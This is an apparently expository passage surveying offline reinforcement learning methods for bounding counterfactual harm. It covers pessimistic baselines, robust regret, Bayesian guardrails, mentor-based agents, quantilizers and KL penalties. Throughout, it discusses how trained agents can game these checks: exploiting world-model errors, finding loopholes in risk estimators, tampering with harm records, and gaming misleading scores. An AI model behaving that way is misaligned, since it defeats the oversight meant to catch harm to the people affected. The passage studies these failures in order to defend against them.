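If model errors make offline training fail, a perfect model should solve the problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. Every penalty based on model uncertainty then becomes zero, so all methods that rely on these penalties become identical. The table compares the scores of this single method under the true dynamics with those of MOBILE, a leading penalty method, under a learned model. The last column shows a method that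 Sims and colleagues propose, also under the true dynamics.

| Dataset | Penalty, learned model | Penalty, true dynamics | Proposed method, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
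| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to limit model error. Training adjusts the estimated value of each state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose rollouts last five steps, and some state takes at least five steps to reach from any recorded state. That state can appear only at the end of a rollout. Its value affects the estimates for earlier states, but training never corrects it, because no rollout continues from there. The value can therefore be far too high. Because the policy is trained to reach high-value states, it learns to seek out such states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states.

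Two further results support this explanation. In training runs with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them, but the rewards in the model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. In a simple environment where a point moves around a plane, supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states the agent visited, made training succeed. The proposed method trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate. With a learned model, it works about as well as the best penalty methods.

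Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for model uncertainty have worked on D4RL largely by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the networks' predictions also differ. A high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty prevents model exploitation.

Model error may matter more outside the main benchmarks. Sims and colleagues note that models for those benchmarks are highly accurate, and that elsewhere model error and value-function errors may occur together. Value-function errors can't explain the fireball trick in Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game, because their algorithm scored simulated games by survival time and used no value function. For harm scores, the findings of Sims and colleagues are a second reason to distrust short rollouts, which rely on a value function to account for later harm. Training may never have corrected that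 function's errors.

### Averaging over models instead

A pessimistic policy that avoids everything uncertain also cannot discover that an unfamiliar action is better. Ni and colleagues drop the penalty and maximise the average return over a posterior, a probability distribution over the models that fit the records. They approximate the posterior with an ensemble of 100 networks. Each simulated episode uses one randomly chosen network throughout, and the policy bases its actions on the episode so far, so it can learn to try actions out and adapt to the results.

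Suppose one treatment cures half of patients, and an untried one cures either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. A pessimistic policy gives the first treatment to all of the next 100 patients and cures 50. A policy that averages over the two possibilities can try the new treatment on ten patients and then use whichever looks better. Ignoring the small chance that ten patients give the wrong impression, it cures about 80 patients if the new treatment is good and about 2 + 45 = 47 if it is bad, for an average of 63.5. The gain depends on experimenting on ten real patients after deployment, and in the bad case three fewer people are cured than under the pessimistic policy. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

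The method has no penalty to hold down the estimated values, so it relies on long rollouts. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 if the rollout lasts five steps but less than 0.01 if it lasts 500. A rollout ends early only if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the records, and many rollouts last hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered this disagreement threshold so that rollouts ended sooner, the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The score fell because values were severely overestimated, as one would expect from the results of Sims and colleagues.

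The score of 80.1 is close to the 83.6 of the best penalised method. Adding a small penalty made almost no difference on average, and a large one reduced the score to 57.4. But the results depended strongly on the data. The method was among the best on 10 of 18 datasets with either poor behaviour or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On one narrow hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Hospital records under a strict guideline are also narrow, because most patients receive the same treatment. Where the default is standard practice, this is evidence for keeping some penalty.

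Averaging over a correct posterior also avoids the optimizer's curse, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's corrected estimates do. But an ensemble only approximates that posterior, and if all its members share a mistake, it gives no weight to the correct answer.

### Correcting the model or stopping the simulation

A designer can also try to remove the model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated events and asking which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success in a maze might prefer a simulated robot that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

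Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two events. Training treats the probability that a person prefers the first as

1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

and adjusts the model to make the recorded answers more probable. If ℓ₁ is −1 and ℓ₂ is −3, for example, the predicted probability is 0.88. If the person chooses the second event, training makes that event more probable in the model relative to the first. RENEW concentrates its questions on states where an ensemble disagrees.

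Learning a model from such answers alone takes about a million of them to match 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In the puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

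Bhamidipaty and colleagues had a program with access to the true dynamics answer the questions, so their results don't reflect human error. They measured the model's accuracy but not the returns of policies trained in it. Even at 97.2% accuracy, about one transition in 36 is wrong, and a single error, such as a gap in a wall, may be enough for a policy to exploit. The method has two further drawbacks for harm baselines. People can see that a robot has passed through a wall, but they can't see that a predicted survival rate of 30% should be 50%. Also, because the questions are chosen where the networks disagree, they will rarely uncover a mistake that all the networks share.

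*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and restricts where the policy may use the model. A simulated episode stops if the networks' disagreement at one step, or the uncertainty accumulated over the episode, exceeds its limit. Kurutach and colleagues chose a random network to make the prediction at every step, which makes the simulated world look more random than the real one. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead combine the networks' predictions, treating them as noisy measurements of one true distribution and giving more weight to the more precise ones.

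With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of driving. In a related method for safe learning, a second policy replaces actions that would lead to failure. Entering a region where the model is uncertain also counts as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by going there. The method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, although it does not rigorously guarantee safety.

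Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the ensemble is unbiased wherever its uncertainty is low. Each drive tests this assumption, because if the ensemble's models share a mistake about the robot's movements, it shows up in the new data and can be corrected in the next model. A hospital that treats every patient can't check its baseline this way, because it never observes what happens without treatment.

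## Judging harm by the worst plausible model

An uncertainty penalty can hide harm when a designer applies it to the default policy's return as well as the agent's. Designers therefore need to be pessimistic about the difference between the two returns. One approach is to compute a policy's harm in every world model that the evidence has not ruled out, called the plausible set, and judge the policy by the highest result.

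### Pessimism about the difference

Suppose the plausible set contains two models, which predict the following average returns.

| | Default policy | Agent's policy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A designer who takes each policy's own worst return gets 4 for the default and 5 for the agent's policy. The harm score is then 4 − 5 = −1, an apparent benefit, although the policy does 2 units of harm if model 1 is right. The designer needs the worst harm within any one model, which is 2. Subtracting the worst outcome from the best baseline gives 10 − 5 = 5, which is safe but too cautious because it combines returns from two models that cannot both be right.

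The three results always come in this order. Write J_M(d) for the default's return in model M and J_M(π) for the return of the agent's policy. Then

min J_M(d) − min J_M(π) ≤ max [J_M(d) − J_M(π)] ≤ max J_M(d) − min J_M(π)

where each minimum and maximum runs over the plausible set. To see why the left-hand inequality holds, take the model in which the agent's policy does worst. The default's return in that model is at least the default's own minimum, so the harm there is at least the left-hand expression. The right-hand inequality holds because no model predicts a baseline above the highest one or an outcome below the lowest one.

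If the true model is in the plausible set, the middle expression is at least as large as the true average harm. The left-hand expression can be smaller than the true average harm, and it can fall as uncertainty about the default grows. Suppose the designer adds a third model, in which the default returns 0 and the agent's policy returns 5. Taking the worst cases separately now gives 0 − 5 = −5, while the worst harm within one model is still 2. With a stepwise baseline, an agent could exploit separate worst cases by moving to states where the default's return is uncertain.

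### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, turn this idea into a planning method. They choose the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over M of [J_M(π) − J_M(d)]

The inner minimum is the worst-case average harm with its sign reversed. The default scores zero against itself in every model, so the best policy scores zero or more. So if the true model is in the plausible set, the chosen policy's true return is at least as high as the default's.

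Their plausible set contains every model whose next-state probabilities are close enough to those estimated from records. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which can be at most 2. With S states, A actions and N independent records of a given action in a given state, the permitted distance is

e = √[(2/N) ln(SA2^S/δ)]

The set then contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the permitted distance is 0.53 with 100 records and 0.17 with 1,000. The formula covers only random error, so if the records are misleading, the set shrinks around the wrong probabilities as more are added.

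A common alternative is to accept a new policy only if its lowest plausible return exceeds the default's highest. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a policy that is certainly better. The new policy takes a slightly better action than the default in a state that the model describes precisely, and both policies then take the same action in a state where the result is very uncertain. The new policy returns 11 when the default returns 10, and −9 when the default returns −10, so it is better by 1 in either case. The test rejects it because −9 is less than 10, and would reject even the default compared with itself, because −10 is also less than 10.

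The best policy may have to act at random. Suppose one action beats the default by 1 in model A and equals it in model B, while another does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by a coin toss beats the default by 0.5 on average in both models.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Even computing the worst-case harm of a single given policy is NP-hard. When only one policy matters, a program can find the worst plausible model by treating each state and action separately. But harm depends on both the agent's policy and the default, and the same transition probabilities can affect both returns. A change that hurts the agent's policy may hurt the default even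 more, so the program has to consider combinations of changes across many states.

The problem becomes tractable if the designer knows exactly what follows from the default's actions, because the default's return is then the same in every plausible model. Petrik and colleagues base an approximate algorithm on this case by setting the model's error to zero for every action the default would take. They argue that the default often generated the data, and that errors in its transitions tend to affect both policies similarly. But for harm baselines, this assumption removes the uncertainty that matters most. If a designer in the two-model example fixed the baseline at 4, the worst harm would be 4 − 5 = −1, and the harmful policy would pass.

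The approximation worked well in their experiments. One task was a grid representing customers' interactions with a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. The approximate algorithm reliably produced policies at least as good as the default, and it did much better than the other methods when there were few samples. Planning with the single best-fitting model could give policies much worse than the default. The approximate algorithm's success is somewhat more reassuring because the records came from random actions, so they did not cover the default's actions especially well. In a second task, trading electricity with a battery, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases, but those results were averaged over only five runs.

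### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same principle without a world model. They distinguish absolute pessimism, which maximises a low estimate of a policy's own return, from relative pessimism, which maximises a low estimate of its advantage over another policy. Their method uses relative pessimism and compares against the policy that collected the data.

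The method trains a policy network against a critic network, which estimates the value of each action. Training adjusts the critic to rate the policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions, but a penalty with weight β discourages estimates that contradict the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

With unlimited data, the resulting policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy for any β of zero or more. The critic can always use the policy's true values without penalty, so the most pessimistic estimate of the advantage never exceeds the true one. The policy can also copy the recorded behaviour, which has an estimated advantage of zero. At β = 0, rewards don't affect the critic and the method reduces to imitation. With limited data, the possible statistical error grows with β, so Cheng and colleagues suggest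 starting at zero and raising β gradually while testing on the real system. Absolute pessimism, by contrast, guarantees an improvement only for well-chosen settings.

Cheng and colleagues compared relative and absolute pessimism by building a version of their method with absolute pessimism and running both versions on 24 D4RL datasets. The relative version had the higher median score on 17, the lower on 5, and tied on 2. The table shows five of the datasets.

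| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Robot hand opening a door, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

In the first three rows, absolute pessimism produced a policy that performed well below the one that collected the data, while relative pessimism matched or beat it. The guarantee failed in practice in the last row, where no setting of β matched the human demonstrators, and neither did any of the other offline methods. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' behaviour lay outside the set of policies their network could represent. The proof requires the default to be in that set, and a default such as "follow standard medical practice"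 might not be.

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to any reference policy, whether or not it collected the data. The method has the same objective as Petrik and colleagues', but its plausible set contains every model that fits the records almost as well as the best-fitting one. The guarantee is also the same if the set includes the true model and the method can represent the reference policy.

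They illustrate it with a row of five cells in which the agent starts in the middle. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost a reward of 1. All the records come from a policy that goes left, while the reference policy goes right. A typical offline method learns to go left because it has no data on the right side. Under relative pessimism, the worst plausible model for a policy that goes left is one in which going right gives a high reward, because the reference policy would then beat it. The agent therefore goes right too. In general, it copies the default where the records have no data, which suits a harm score because the default does no harm relative to itself.

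The practical version trains a single model instead of an ensemble. While the policy trains, the program keeps adjusting the model to favour the reference policy and to fit the records. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets with a near-expert reference policy that often took actions missing from the records. The learned policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and strictly better on five. But "no worse" means only that the confidence intervals overlap, so a somewhat worse policy could pass if the results were noisy. Matching the reference was still an achievement, because the reference did better than a policy learned from the records alone on 12 of the 14 datasets.

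Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the program does not come close to finding the worst plausible model. Training then favours policies when the program fails to find the models in which they cause harm, just as training with a single model favours policies that exploit its errors.

Relative pessimism can also leave a poor default in place. If the default is optimal in even one plausible model, no policy beats it in that model, so no policy has a guaranteed advantage over it. This holds even for a reckless default that is optimal only in a very optimistic model. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that choosing the reference policy means choosing the goal of learning. They also show that running the method again with its own output as the reference does not improve the policy further.

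These methods limit average harm but not harm to individuals. In Richens and colleagues' example, Treatment 2 would easily qualify as no worse than leaving patients untreated, even though its expected harm is 0.1.

### Bounds from credible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm could be too high. Harm can be any event that either happens or does not, such as "a patient dies who would have lived under the default". Each theory in the framework is a world model that also gives the probability of harm. If harm is counterfactual, each theory must supply both the outcome and the baseline, so the guardrail is automatically pessimistic about the difference between them.

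They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. A vote could go wrong if the member with the true theory is in the minority. But if the committee always acts on the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, it never underestimates the true probability. Some members may hold absurd theories, however, so the guardrail uses each theory's posterior probability to account for how credible the theory is.

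Proposition 3.3 applies when the data are independent samples from a fixed process. For each theory τ, multiply its posterior P(τ) by the probability h(τ) that the proposed action causes harm according to that theory. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product and τ* the true theory. After enough data, h(τ*) is at most h(τ̃). The proof is short. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

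P(τ*)h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃)h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*)h(τ*)

and dividing by P(τ*) gives the result.

The proposition does not specify how much data is enough. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of only 0.2 so far and puts the risk at 0.5, while another theory has a posterior of 0.8 and puts the risk at 0.2. Multiplying posterior by risk gives 0.10 for the true theory and 0.16 for the other, so the guardrail uses the other theory's risk of 0.2, which is less than half the true risk. The proposition also requires that all theories predict different observations.

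Proposition 4.5 drops the requirement that theories differ in their predictions. It also drops the independence assumption, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect which data it sees. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. For posteriors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the top two theories at α = 0.2 and the top three at α = 0.1. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives.

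If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the harm of any action. This holds because the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the prior weight is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005, so the guardrail must include very improbable theories.

Unlike an unbiased estimate, this guarantee covers all actions at once, so it is not weakened when an agent searches through a million actions for a low harm score. But it depends on exact posteriors and on a prior that gives the true theory some weight. Bengio and colleagues give a simple example in which the prior excludes the true theory. The coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, with equal and opposite biases. The posterior never settles, and each theory's probability comes close to 1 infinitely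 often.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a ten-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, or arms, and receives a random reward. A list of ten zeros and ones describes each arm, and there is one hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a one. The agent starts out considering all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely and learns from the rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends.

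The agent seeks high rewards, but they can also trigger an explosion, as when profit conflicts with safety. The explosion threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm. The guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C.

Across 10,000 episodes per setting, the results of the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, it used little more than the most probable theory, rarely rejected an arm, and allowed frequent explosions. It rejected almost all arms when α was close to 0, which led to few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over the posterior, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the one with a low α, although the task violates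 its assumptions.

Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the guarantee is uninformative when α is above about 0.001. The permissive and intermediate settings therefore had little or no theoretical protection. For larger values of α, the estimates were still at least as high as the true risk more often than the guarantee required. But when an arm's true risk was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. The overestimates came mostly from safer arms, so a good overall success rate hid failures on the dangerous ones.

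The choice of the limit C also has to account for risk accumulating over many steps. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to limit excessive caution and how to compute the posteriors efficiently. They expect to use neural networks to estimate the risk, and ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". If the search for the most harmful credible theory fails for even a few harmful actions, an agent trained to get its proposals accepted could learn to find those actions. The guarantee therefore protects against an agent's search for loopholes when the risk is calculated exactly, but may not when it is approximated.

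### Deferring to a mentor

Bengio and colleagues mention that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might remedy excessive caution. Cohen and Hutter had already analysed an idealised agent with such a mentor in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case return among those models. When the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst-case return, the agent may let the mentor choose the action.

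In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result about any event that has never happened, provided that the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. For each such event, the agent considers a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No data can count against the twin before the event happens. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, so the agent avoids causing the event. The probability that it never causes the event for the first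 time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the twin's prior weight divided by w. For w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a probability of 95% requires β = 0.99995.

The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it, which is a great strength against unforeseen disasters. But the result does not distinguish good events from bad ones, so it also applies to the first cure of a disease. The agent is pessimistic about absolute outcomes and computes no baseline. To limit harm relative to standard practice, a designer could make standard practice the mentor, but the agent is guaranteed to match the mentor's average return only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models.

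### Caution that never relaxes

More data normally shrinks the set of credible theories. This does not happen with theories that differ only about unobserved baselines. By Bayes' rule, for two theories τ₁ and τ₂ and data D,

P(τ₁ | D)/P(τ₂ | D) = [P(τ₁)/P(τ₂)] × [P(D | τ₁)/P(D | τ₂)]

If both theories agree on the probability of every possible record, the last ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Cohen and Hutter apply this to harm baselines, so what follows is an inference from their mathematics.

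Suppose a trial has established both survival rates for treatment 2 but not the coupling, so one theory puts its harm at 0 and another at 0.2. The prior favours the first theory by nine to one, and the data have eliminated all others. The posteriors are then 0.9 and 0.1, and more data will not change them or the decisions based on them. At α = 0.05, both theories are credible, so the estimated harm is 0.2 and a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 rejects the treatment. At α = 0.15, only the first theory is credible, so the guardrail approves the treatment.

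The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 can permanently underestimate harm when theories predict the same observations. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.2 and a harm of 0.2, while its rival has a posterior of 0.8 and a harm of 0.1. Multiplying posterior by harm gives 0.04 for the true theory and 0.08 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's harm of 0.1, half the true figure, however much data arrives. The proposition rules this out only by assuming that all theories predict different observations.

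The same thing happens with the plausible sets of Petrik and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues when the models disagree only about states where nobody follows the default. No records can settle the disagreement, so the models remain in the set and the agent keeps copying the default in those states. Trying the default there would settle this disagreement, but it would not settle one about the coupling.

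Bengio and colleagues discuss a related pair of theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions while the recording works, so they keep their prior odds. If the recording fails, the data match the theory about recorded harm and count against the theory about real harm. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain credible until the first failure. A guardrail could therefore try to prevent the first instance of tampering with the records, if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

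Permanent caution is useful in this case because an agent rarely needs to tamper with records to do its job. The same is partly true of unprecedented events, and the mentor can end that caution by causing a harmless event that refutes its twin model. But permanent caution about the coupling could block any treatment that some patients do not survive, and a mentor cannot end it by demonstration. The designer then has to rely on knowledge of the mechanism, or accept that the prior and α determine which treatments the guardrail allows.

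### An error rate that depends on the policy

In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a guarantee is no stronger than the model's reliability justifies. They want this to include Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as probabilities. For example, the model could list possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check the safety specification for every behaviour listed.

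They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker for harm baselines, because an agent can carry out a plan by predicting the effects of its own actions, without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

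To show how a guarantee can reflect uncertainty, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose a proof shows that a policy satisfies a specification for n steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e per step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)^n

because the chance of avoiding an error is at least 1 − e at each step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this gives 0.999^100, or about 90%.

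The calculation is correct, but the error rate e depends on which states the policy visits. Suppose a designer measures an error rate of 0.001 on records of ordinary behaviour. The agent then trains in the model and finds a policy that scores well partly because it steers into situations where the model is wrong, which raises the error rate to 0.05 per step. The formula now guarantees only a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of safety. The real chance may be higher, since many errors would not lead to a violation, but selecting for a low harm score favours errors that hide harm.

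The bound therefore holds only if e covers every policy the agent might choose. Measuring the error rate of the finished policy would avoid this problem, but that requires running the policy in the real world before anyone knows whether it is safe. A worst-case error rate over all states and actions would also work, but no one can determine it from records alone.

A specification that limits counterfactual harm depends on correct predictions of both the outcome and the baseline. If the error rate of 0.001 per step applies to both, the chance of an error in at least one of the two 100-step predictions is at most 2 × 9.5% = 19%, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 81%. Running the policy would let us measure the error rate for outcomes but not for the baseline.

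## Limiting how hard the policy is optimised

Some defences work without knowing where the world model is wrong. They limit how far optimisation can move an agent from behaviour that people already accept, so unnoticed errors affect its behaviour less. As in an earlier example, step-by-step training can find the one policy in a million that a model wrongly scores as harmless. An agent that instead picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of policies has a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 of picking that policy.

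### Quantilizers

An agent that picks this way is a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by predicted score and draws one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and c(a) its true cost. A quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. The probability Q(a) that it takes action a is therefore at most D(a)/q. If no cost is negative, then

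Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected true cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. The world model affects only how actions are ranked, and the bound holds for any ranking, even one that puts the most harmful actions first. If the cost is true harm, the bound holds despite errors in the predicted outcome, the baseline and the coupling.

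Taylor also proved that any strategy with a better guarantee must stay closer to the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. All the hidden cost could lie on the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest factor, and a quantilizer caps that factor at 1/q. There is no such cap if the strategy always chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. When there are very many actions, each has a base probability close to zero, so choosing one with certainty raises its probability by an enormous factor.

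### When the bound is empty

Suppose harm is 1 if a patient dies who would otherwise have lived, and 0 if not. If doctors' choices do an average harm of 0.001, a quantilizer based on them does an average harm of at most 0.01 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.001 the bound is 1, which no policy can exceed anyway.

Nobody can measure the base distribution's true harm directly, but a designer can measure its death rate, and harm in this sense cannot exceed that rate, whatever the coupling. If 0.5% of patients die under the doctors' choices, average harm is at most 0.005, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes average harm of at most 0.05. This is a rare guarantee against coupling errors that needs only observable data. But if the disease kills 20% of treated patients, the bound is useless for any q up to 0.2, because it is then at least 1.

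The bound also requires that no cost be negative, which the truncated harm formula ensures. Carey extends the guarantee to actions that can do up to c units of hidden good. If the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is 0.1 for c = 0 but 9.1 for c = 1. The base distribution's average may be low because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer could keep the harms and discard the benefits. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

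Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step, the probability of a particular sequence of T actions can rise by a factor of (1/q)^T, which is 1,000 for three decisions at q = 0.1. Drawing a whole course of treatment at once keeps the factor at 1/q but requires a base distribution over whole courses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to step-by-step decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

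*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises broader objections. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how a designer would estimate its expected error. As the designer lowers q, performance seems to improve while the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its method when it modifies itself or builds other agents. A related worry is that the agent might delegate to a maximiser, but MIRI replies that a suitable base distribution would make this very improbable. For a harm baseline, the base distribution also needs variety, because if standard practice prescribes one treatment for everybody, a quantilizer based on it has no other treatment to choose.

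### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games by giving the agents a misleading score. In a pinball game, for example, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Only the true score counted this as a loss. The quantilizers learned by copying the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, they had higher true scores than agents trained to maximise the misleading score.

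Compared with copying all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on a one-legged hopper that earned points for leaning forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two games. One of these was pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments used only five training runs per method, and the networks only approximated a true quantilizer. The results support limiting optimisation but give little reason to expect improvement over the demonstrators. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for planning in a learned world model.

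### What a KL penalty limits

A more common approach is to subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where π is the new policy and π₀ the reference. Its unit is the nat. Developers use this penalty when they train language models on rewards learned from people's judgements.

The KL divergence is an average over the new policy's actions, so it can be modest even if the probability of one rare action has risen enormously. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats and takes a one-in-a-million action at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 38% of the time. Even with a limit of 0.05 nats, a policy could take it about 0.6% of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with automatically checked answers, makes the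 general point that a KL limit keeps exploitation rare if the limit is tight and exploitation is already rare under the reference policy. The penalty does not depend on which answers are correct, so it discourages good and bad departures from the reference alike.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a KL divergence close to zero may not keep a score meaningful. They write the score as true utility plus an error. If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference but occasionally takes an action with an enormous error.

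Suppose the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. A policy that takes actions with errors above 10,000 once in 1,000 episodes gains about 15 in average score, with a divergence of about 0.02 nats. If it instead takes actions with errors above a million once in 100,000 episodes, it also gains about 15, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

In these examples, the policy's true performance hardly changes if each episode can do only limited harm. The designer sees a large but false improvement, which is a failure of usefulness more than of safety. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the problem. A truncated harm score cannot fall below zero, so understated harm alone cannot produce these runaway gains, but an overstated task reward still can.

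If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, and found mostly light-tailed scores. In one test, they searched for text with an extremely high score, and a policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the reference by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in score. This is fairly reassuring for those two models, although the search covered only a small part of the possible texts. Errors in world models may have different tails, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice.

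### When the reference is a learned copy

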